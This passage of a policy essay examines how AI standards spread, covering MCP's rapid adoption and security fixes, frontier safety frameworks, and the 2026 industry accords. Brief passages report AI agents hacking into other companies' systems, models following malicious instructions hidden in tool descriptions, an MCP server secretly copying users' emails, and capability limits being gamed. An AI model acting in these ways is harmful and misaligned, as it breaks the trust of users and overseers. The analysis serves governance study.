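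If certificates do acquire a strong network effect, they will become more useful as more companies adopt them, even if the models are no safer. Suppliers and buyers save the same time on questionnaires whether or not the audit is demanding, and a supplier that wants only the paperwork will look for the easiest auditor. Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006 are supposed to prevent this.

A widely accepted certificate could also become hard to replace. Suppose researchers later develop a much better standard that measures how models behave. Companies that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would have to pay for another audit before their customers asked for the new certificate, and customers would have little reason to ask for it while few suppliers had it.

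## What do the protocols used by AI agents already show?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as searching files, sending email or running code. To do this it has to connect to other software, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection. MCP is an interoperability standard, like IPv6, but it has spread much faster. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, a rival company, supported it by March 2025.

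### Why MCP spread quickly

Before MCP, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool, so 10 applications and 100 tools could require 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 110. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this saving as the way MCP reduced the effort of adding tools.

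In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the AI application that connects to it. The client requests a list of tools from the server and passes their descriptions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. A server can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine.

A developer who wrote an MCP server for a private database could use it the same day through Anthropic's Claude application, even if nobody else adopted MCP. MCP therefore had the stand-alone benefit that IPv6 lacked. It also had a network effect, since servers written for Claude became useful to OpenAI's customers when OpenAI added support. The specification and code were open, so OpenAI did not have to pay a competitor to use them.

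Some early adopters were months ahead of the large companies. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of an unofficial server for Google Calendar that appeared on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tools in April 2025, and OpenAI added its own in August 2025.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025 to let agents work together, would be a useful comparison. It needs an agent at both ends, so a lone adopter probably gains less from it than from MCP, unless that adopter runs several agents. But Bucknall and colleagues concentrate on MCP because it has the most users and offers the most evidence.

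### How many servers are there?

Bucknall and colleagues cite Stein's count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026. They compare this with the early Internet, which took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

Stein searched public code and server directories and found 73,338 potential servers. He removed duplicates, projects that no user had marked as a favourite, and entries that were only documentation or did not clearly describe any tools. That left 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools. Even a verified server may be a hobby project that nobody runs, so the comparison with Internet computers is loose.

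Later counts cover different things. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for remote servers that answered when contacted. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted entries in MCP's official registry. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) collected addresses from directories, published code and public logs of website certificates.

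| Count by | Published or measured | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February 2026 | Possible servers | 73,338 |
| Stein | February 2026 | Verified servers with described tools | 19,388 |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | Remote servers that answered | 7,973 |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 21,643 |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | November 2026 | Possible remote addresses | 332,130 |
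| Pouryousef and colleagues | November 2026 | Addresses that answered and listed their tools | 101,363 |

The methods differ too much for these numbers to form a growth curve. Many servers are also short-lived. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 working servers had become unreachable about three days later.

Measures of use are stronger evidence that people have adopted MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the protocol, reports that by August 2026 ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many tool calls as in January. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code for building clients and servers, are also downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. That figure is less informative, because an automated system may download the same package every time it starts a new machine.

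### Could early weaknesses become permanent?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that this speed carries a risk. MCP's first version did not require remote servers to check who was connecting, and developers built clients and servers around the early versions. A safer version has to either work with this installed base or break it, and a developer who upgrades alone may gain little until the other side upgrades too. HTTPS spread slowly for partly similar reasons. Fixing the protocol would therefore become harder the longer it was delayed.

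They claim only that the conditions for such a deficit exist in MCP, not that they have measured one. To prove a deficit, a researcher would have to show that repairs become slower or more expensive as adoption grows. Finding many insecure servers would not be enough, because a young protocol could have many that are still easy to fix. Some weaknesses also have no good technical fix yet, such as a model's tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description.

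In a well-documented repair, MCP added optional authorisation in March 2025. It used OAuth, a common system that lets one application act on a user's account with another service. The user approves the request in a browser, and the service sends a temporary code to the application's return address, which the application then exchanges for access.

Before an application makes a request, the service needs a record of which application it is and where to send the code. Developers traditionally register each application by hand, which is impractical when many applications might connect to thousands of servers. The MCP specification therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an application register itself automatically when it connects.

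Zhou and colleagues found flaws in this step on 115 of the 119 servers they tested, or 96.6%. Nearly all of these accepted any return address from an anonymous applicant, so a code could be sent to an impostor. The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, so the percentage does not apply to MCP servers in general, or even to all those with authorisation. Of the 7,973 servers that answered, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised dynamic registration. Even if all 1,118 had the flaw, they would make up 14% of the servers that answered. Another 41% had no authentication, although most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations.

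In the November 2025 version of MCP, the preferred method became the Client ID Metadata Document. The application's maker publishes a file on its own website listing the application's name and return addresses, and the file's web address serves as the application's identity. A stranger cannot easily change that file. MCP kept dynamic registration as a fallback for services that did not support the new method. In July 2026, MCP deprecated dynamic registration, which means it still works but a later version will remove it.

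A server that accepts the old registration method as a fallback, without restrictions, keeps the old flaw even if it also supports the new method. If its owner turns the old method off, applications that support only that method can no longer connect. The owner can instead keep the old method and restrict the return addresses it accepts, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Owners can do this alone, so the need for coordination explains only part of the problem.

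Another of their findings suggests that developers had simply fallen behind the specification. Since March 2025 it has required clients to use a one-time secret that ties each login to the program that started it. Yet 81 of the 119 servers accepted logins without the secret or with a weakened form of it. Zhou and colleagues think many developers built only what they needed to make connections work while the specification was changing quickly.

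### The dispute over starting local servers

In April 2026 OX Security criticised the way MCP starts servers on a user's computer. The client reads a command from its configuration file and passes it to the operating system without checking it. OX Security warned that anyone who could influence the file could run their own programs. The official SDKs work this way, so software built with them does too.

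One proposed fix was for clients to start only verified servers, each described in a published file called a manifest. Anthropic replied that the reported problem was not a vulnerability in MCP. It said the protocol relies on the configuration being trustworthy, and the developer of each AI application is responsible for protecting it. MCP's maintainers then updated its security policy to make this position clear.

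Both sides have a reasonable case. A configuration file exists to specify what the application runs, and someone who can alter it may already have considerable access to the computer. But a check in the official SDKs would protect users of many applications at once, whereas if each developer has to add one, some will do it badly or not at all.

The fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a manifest. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to show how coordination becomes harder as more people adopt a protocol. But Anthropic's stated reason was about who should be trusted, so the dispute does not establish that the number of existing servers determined the outcome.

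### A breaking change in July 2026

Three months later, MCP's maintainers did break compatibility. Until then, a client and server began with a handshake to agree on a version, and the server could then keep a record of the session. A busy service with many copies of its server had to send each request to a copy that could find the right record. The July specification removed the handshake and the sessions. Each request now carries the information the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

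Companies that run servers had an immediate reason to want this change. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, GitHub, which hosts software projects, could remove a database it had been consulting on every request. Requiring manifests for local servers would have given their developers no comparable benefit. The two cases suggest that the benefit to whoever does the work matters at least as much as how disruptive the change is.

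The change also affected how clients and servers agree on a version. The 2024 rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* required them to settle on one version for the whole session. Now each request includes its version. If the server does not support that version, it returns an error listing the ones it does, and the client can try again. This constant use of the version field should help protect it from ossification.

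A server written before July 2026 does not support these rules, so a new client also needs a way to fall back to the old behaviour. The Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, a guide to one of the official SDKs, calls the old behaviour "legacy" and the new behaviour "modern". In automatic mode, the client first sends a modern query, then uses the old handshake if the server does not support the query. A connection fails only when one side is legacy-only and the other is modern-only.

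The Model Context Protocol (2026) change log also sets out a new policy for retiring features. A deprecated feature normally stays in the specification for at least twelve months, though the maintainers can shorten this to ninety days in exceptional cases. Zuplo, a software vendor, points out that the July version deleted the handshake and sessions without any such period, and that no feature has yet completed the new process.

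Retiring part of a protocol can take years, even when the protocol is young. MCP replaced HTTP+SSE, an older method of carrying messages, in March 2025, but the formal twelve-month period before removal did not start until July 2026. HTTP+SSE therefore cannot normally be removed before July 2027, 28 months after its replacement arrived.

### How fast do servers upgrade?

The suppliers adopted the July version very quickly. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the four main SDKs supported it on the day it came out. GitHub had already updated its server, and Cloudflare also supported it from the first day. These examples come from the protocol's promoters, who had an incentive to pick the fastest companies. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a more gradual introduction across its own products.

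There is little evidence for everyone else. On 12 November 2026, 107 days after the specification dropped the old handshake, Pouryousef and colleagues tried that handshake on all 332,130 addresses in their census, and 101,363 completed it. The old behaviour was clearly still widespread, but we cannot tell how many servers had upgraded, because a server that supports both versions would also have answered. A server that did not answer was not necessarily modern either, since almost half of the addresses required credentials and others may have been dead.

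Many users did not keep up with earlier changes to MCP. Li and colleagues, writing when the protocol was little more than a year old, cite a finding that over half of clients supported only HTTP+SSE, a connection method that had been replaced. They also cite measurements of 184 servers on a commercial platform, only a small fraction of which supported both HTTP+SSE and its replacement. Four versions of MCP had come out in 13 months, so a developer who took a year to update could be several versions out of date.

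Kraishan's data suggest that many owners rarely update their servers. Only 8,900 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry, or 41%, had more than one published version. Some of the rest were probably too new to need an update, and the owner of a remote server can change its code without publishing a new version. The figure is therefore a rough guide to maintenance and weak evidence of which version of the protocol a server uses.

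### Will agent protocols change faster than the Internet?

A change to MCP can reach a large share of developers through its official SDKs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 81.1% of applications used an official SDK, while the remaining 18.9% had their own client code. Developers who wrote their own code have to make each change themselves. Those who use an SDK still have to install the new version, but it supports both the old and new behaviour.

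Control over MCP is also much more concentrated than control over the Internet's protocols. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say on the specification. All of MCP's leaders work for the eight top-tier members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which are Amazon's AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's charter allows no more than eight members in that tier, each with a seat on the governing board, while the next tier shares a single seat. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

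At the IETF, a committee of ten randomly chosen contributors appoints many of the leaders, and contributors can start a process to remove them. MCP has no equivalent. Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could block a feature, including a security measure, that did not suit their employers, though they do not accuse anyone of doing so. They also accept that concentrated power might help security, because a few people can insist on it.

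These companies influence adoption more through their products than through the charter. If ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's assistants all stopped using the old handshake on the same date, any server that depended on their users would have to upgrade. This would work like a flag day, but it would not reach every server. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) points out that no authority can make people install secure versions, which leaves a gap between finding a flaw and fixing it.

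Automatic updates can narrow that gap. When a company updates a remote server, all its users get the new version at once, whereas an IPv6 upgrade could involve a router in every home. But updates can also do harm. One unofficial server for sending email worked properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying messages to an outsider. In Kraishan's data, 4.2% of the servers with more than one version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Such a move may be legitimate, but users get no warning. Kraishan recommends that clients keep each server at a version the user has approved, which guards against malicious updates but may also delay security fixes.

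Translation is another way to avoid waiting for every developer to upgrade. Alibaba Cloud runs a gateway, described by Li and colleagues, that converts between incompatible versions of MCP, so neither agents nor servers have to change their software. But as with translators for IPv6, a good gateway also gives the owner of an old server less reason to upgrade.

The third difference is that AI can do much of the programming. Stein found clear signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true shares are probably higher, because he counted only labelled traces of AI use. These figures cover new servers, and nobody has yet measured how often AI converts old ones. AI should still reduce the work of conversion, which lowers critical mass, as cheaper tools did in the example of 100 networks. But someone has to ask for the conversion, test the result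 and put it into service, and an abandoned server has nobody to do this. Easier programming also leads to more new servers, which may need upgrading later.

All three differences make MCP easier to change, but they do not give a server's owner a reason to protect other people. Pouryousef and colleagues studied servers that insert paid advertisements into the results an agent receives. They found evidence of advertising at only 0.57% of the addresses that answered, but only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements they examined had an explicit label. They propose a standard label that the AI application could show to the user regardless of what the model wrote.

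The SDKs could distribute such a label within days, but an owner who earns a commission may not fill it in honestly, because admitting the commission could reduce sales. The label would be an externality standard carried by an interoperability standard, and it would probably need pressure from the companies that make AI applications. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that these companies, and the directories that list servers, could check the labels against the commission codes in the links.

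## What happens to an AI developer that adopts a safety standard before its rivals?

An AI developer that tests its models more carefully than its rivals may release them later and lose business. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind their rivals.

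A News gives no figure for the cost. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often say that caution is expensive, but they have published little that would let outsiders check that claim.

### What going first costs

A delay hurts a developer mainly because its rivals are not delayed too. Much of the loss from delay would disappear if they all adopted the same standard, so that loss is a first-mover disadvantage in the strict sense. The cost of testing doesn't depend on moving first, because a developer pays for its own tests whether or not anyone else runs any.

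| Cost | Evidence of its size | Would it shrink if rivals adopted too? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed releases | One delay of six weeks, with no estimate in money | Yes, mostly |
| Computing | 1% for one part of testing, in an early policy | No |
| Staff time | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Partly, if developers share methods |
| Disclosing weaknesses | Public criticism, but no measured loss of business | Partly |
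| Customers lost to rivals | Assertion only | Yes |

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. To use invented numbers, suppose a new model normally leads the market for 26 weeks before a rival matches it. If only its developer spends six more weeks on safety, the lead shrinks to 20 weeks, a loss of 23%. If the rival also takes six more weeks, the lead stays at 26 weeks.

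Being late may also matter less than developers fear. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn more about the market and face clearer rules. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

Anthropic changed two of its testing rules in 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The 2023 version used a figure of 1% of computing for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test, and called for a full round of tests after every three months of improvements. Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a more general requirement. It also lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had made teams put frequent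 tests ahead of thorough ones. Staff time therefore seems to have been a tighter limit than computing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to disclose that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An academic quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* cited the disclosures as a reason not to trust companies to police themselves. A developer that kept quiet about a similar incident would have avoided that criticism.

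A cautious developer may also lose customers, though this is the least certain of these disadvantages. The spread of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that some business customers prefer a supplier with a safety certificate, but it doesn't show how many would wait six weeks for a safer model.

### When rivals would hold back together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat careful development as a collective action problem, like the one in the earlier payoff table for a safety standard. A company "cooperates" if it keeps its spending on safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level. It weighs four outcomes: both companies cooperate (a), it cooperates alone (b), it alone cuts corners (c), or both cut corners (d). If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

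pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour restraint. One is trust, which is p itself. The others each change one of the payoffs.

Suppose the payoffs are a = 4, b = −3, c = 5 and d = 0. The company then does better by cutting corners whatever it expects its rivals to do, because 5 is better than 4 and 0 is better than −3. More trust in its rivals would therefore not help. In the table, the payoffs change one at a time, and each change stays in place for the later cases.

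| Condition | Change in the example | The company cooperates if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Low advantage | Customers avoid a company that cuts corners, so c falls from 5 to 3 | 75% |
| Low exposure | Tests become quicker, so b rises from −3 to −1 | 50% |
| Shared upside | Public trust makes joint restraint more valuable, so a rises from 4 to 6 | 25% |
| Shared downside | An accident would hurt both companies, so d falls from 0 to −2 | It cooperates at any p |

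Companies find it harder to resist cutting corners when they are nearly level, because doing so is then more likely to put one of them ahead. Expecting to deal with each other for years makes restraint easier, but Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make the race more like a one-off game, with little chance to punish a company that breaks its word.

They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, legal liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety, so that, for example, a company can't sell a drug if it skips the trials.

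We can't use the analysis to predict how AI companies will behave, because nobody knows the real payoffs. Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem. They also acknowledge that it may be unclear in practice whether a company is keeping an agreement, and the model doesn't include this uncertainty.

### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a developer's own set of rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when it finds them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original version defined levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

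METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges its influence. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below thresholds it would set itself.

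The 16 signatures came within eight months of the first framework, which is very quick compared with the other standards described so far. But writing and publishing a framework takes little work compared with using it. The companies also wrote different rules, so the result is more like 16 separate standards than a shared one.

A company that is the only adopter of its own standard can also rewrite it. Anthropic's safety policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes loosened it. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. Other changes tightened it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, the power to approve outside reviewers.

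### What the frameworks say about rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so. It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

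In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Anthropic made the last and largest change. On 24 February 2026 it released a complete rewrite of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the current text, Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the industry recommendations] unilaterally".

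The difference between what Anthropic promises to do itself and what it recommends for the industry is clearest for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even well-funded teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that recommendation would probably require much tighter security.

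An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed to do so |
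| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research to a degree the policy defines. Firstpost's report that Anthropic had removed its promise to pause is slightly too simple, because Anthropic still commits to delays in the first two rows.

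But neither row covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is where keeping a promise would hurt a developer most. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of showing that its safeguards are strong. The chance that all four do so is only 41%. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that is a weaker commitment.

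### The reasons and the replies

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

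This is a reasonable account of what could happen, but Anthropic accepts that the situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore trying to avoid a future loss when it loosened the promise, and the change is not evidence that it had already lost its position through restraint.

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). Its conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause could also start a chain reaction. If every developer aims to stay only a little safer than the least careful one, the least careful developer sets the level of safeguards for all of them, which is much the same outcome that Anthropic fears. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a different objection, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't clearly state how much assurance safeguards have to provide.

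A narrow promise may still be better than a broad one that a company would abandon under pressure. Rivals would have little reason to trust the broad promise. Also, if Anthropic relies on its rivals' conduct to justify taking a high risk, it must now publish a comparison with competitors, say what it did to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The greater problem is that conditional promises can leave everyone waiting, as in the penguin effect. If each developer will hold back only after it has strong evidence that all the others are doing so, someone has to supply the first evidence. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know which situation it is in because it will lack the information to tell.

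### Signing together

Developers could avoid the wait by committing at the same time. They tried this twice in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI proposed a third attempt.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 November | Proposed 30 November |
| Developers committed | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others | None |
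| Notable absentees | Amazon and Microsoft | Google and Meta | Not applicable yet |
| Who checks | An auditor that each company hires | Independent experts | Undecided |
| Legal penalty | None | None | Undecided |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page, signed by President Trump and an executive from each company. The companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. Trump called this "morally binding". AP notes that the companies were already doing some of these things, which probably made it easier to sign.

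The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

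Because the six companies share a deadline, none has to hire an auditor before the others, much as World IPv6 Launch spared websites from going first. Anyone could test whether a website had turned on IPv6. Outsiders can also find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will have more trouble judging whether the audit was any good. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so one could hire a much more lenient auditor than another. They did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which might narrow the difference.

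Askell and colleagues compare two older schemes that suggest what the Accord lacks. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry body, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues think this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

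Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. A signatory that slowed down could still lose business to a company outside the agreement.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers also promised to report known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems, and set up ways to shut those systems down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm.

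A common format would make it easier to compare developers and see which were falling behind. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's statement, and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that outside testing applies only "where appropriate". Six countries signed, but the United States did not, although its treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

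Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements, Google and Meta signed only the American one, and Microsoft signed only the French one, so neither agreement covers all five companies.

Developers that adopt a standard together also face a legal risk that a lone adopter does not. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. The law firm thinks the Accord's regular meetings may raise similar concerns. An agreement to hire auditors seems fairly safe, but one to hold back better products looks much more like the collusion that antitrust law forbids.

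### A common limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed an agreement of the riskier kind. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could monitor and understand their models better. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he wants to hurry because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and safety work might not keep up.

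On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards improved, but would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they said common standards would keep developers that put safety first from being at a competitive disadvantage, which in Askell and colleagues' terms would reduce those developers' exposure.

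Such an agreement works only if developers can tell when someone has crossed a limit. OpenAI's suggested measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one that comes next. If it gives a passage of N tokens an overall probability P, its perplexity is

P^(−1/N).

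Lower perplexity means better predictions, but the number also depends on how the developer divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one divides the passage into 6 tokens and the other into 12, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the passage equally well.

Developers could fix this by measuring per letter instead of per token, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of the models had seen in training. InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories are difficult to compare. He also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

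Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. A developer near the limit could use this to make its model much better at real tasks without making it any better at predicting text.

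The objection is strong because a limit that developers can get around penalises those who respect its purpose. It applies less to a set of tests, which OpenAI is also considering. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it, and this gap may be harder to fill. His only example was a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Google, Meta and SpaceX would also have to agree.

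Two rivals have published figures that at least one of them considers commercially sensitive. Askell and colleagues expect such openness to build trust if others return it. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House Accord, which would bring in the other signatories.

### What a leader can gain alone

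A developer that adopts a safety practice early may influence the rules that all developers later have to follow. GovAI says developers' safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer that already does what a new law requires has less to change than its rivals, so it recovers part of what it spent by adopting early.

A company may not have to be especially careful to get this influence. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive proposed the Accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Early frameworks may have shaped the Accord's contents, but access to the president seems to have mattered too.

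A leader can also show that a practice is affordable. Its rivals can then no longer claim that the practice is impossible, and they can copy the method instead of inventing it. Anthropic makes a promise along these lines in the third row of its table, so a competitor that introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost puts pressure on Anthropic to match it. If other developers made the same promise, one company's improvement could spread to all of them without a joint agreement.

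Anthropic's use of embedded outside assessors is a first test of early adoption. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This goes well beyond its written policy, which requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

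About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI, a close rival, adopted a similar practice within weeks of Anthropic, as we would expect if leading by example works. But OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic. Both companies had already promised in September to work with an outside auditor, and agreements with four organisations probably took more than a month to negotiate. The evidence would be stronger if Google, Meta or SpaceX gave outsiders comparable access, beyond the auditor they have promised to hire.

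The assessors might also help with the measurement problem. METR now works inside two competing developers, so it could in principle run the same test on both their models and report whether either had crossed a limit, without sharing one company's secrets with the other. Neither company has announced such an arrangement.

No assessor has yet reported a serious weakness shortly before a release, which is when the practice would cost a developer the most. If Anthropic lost customers over such a report while developers without assessors lost none, those developers would have a good reason not to let assessors in. If customers instead began to distrust developers without assessors, those developers would lose more by holding out than by adopting the practice.

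## Can law make an AI standard spread?

A law that binds every developer removes much of the disadvantage of taking precautions first, because rivals have to take them too. But governments have a mixed record of getting people to use the standards they choose.

### A mandate that failed

In the 1980s, governments in Europe and the United States backed OSI, a set of networking standards from ISO that competed with TCP/IP. From August 1990, US federal agencies that bought network equipment had to ask for products that supported OSI. The US government dropped the requirement in 1995, when the Internet was already growing quickly on TCP/IP.

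The rule covered what agencies bought but not what they used. A vendor could add OSI to a product that also ran TCP/IP, and an agency could buy the product and leave OSI switched off. In Thaler and Aboba's terms, the rule encouraged implementation but did little for deployment or use. Government purchasing rules for IPv6 later had much the same weakness.

The mandate also set no date for turning off TCP/IP. ARPANET's managers could disable its old protocol in 1983 because they ran the network, but no one could do the same to TCP/IP in 1990. An agency that relied on OSI alone would have lost contact with the universities and companies that used TCP/IP. Finished OSI products were also scarce, while TCP/IP came with a popular version of the Unix operating system that the US Department of Defense had helped to fund.

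The federal mandate for HTTPS, by contrast, required websites to use a finished standard, and free certificates became available before the deadline.

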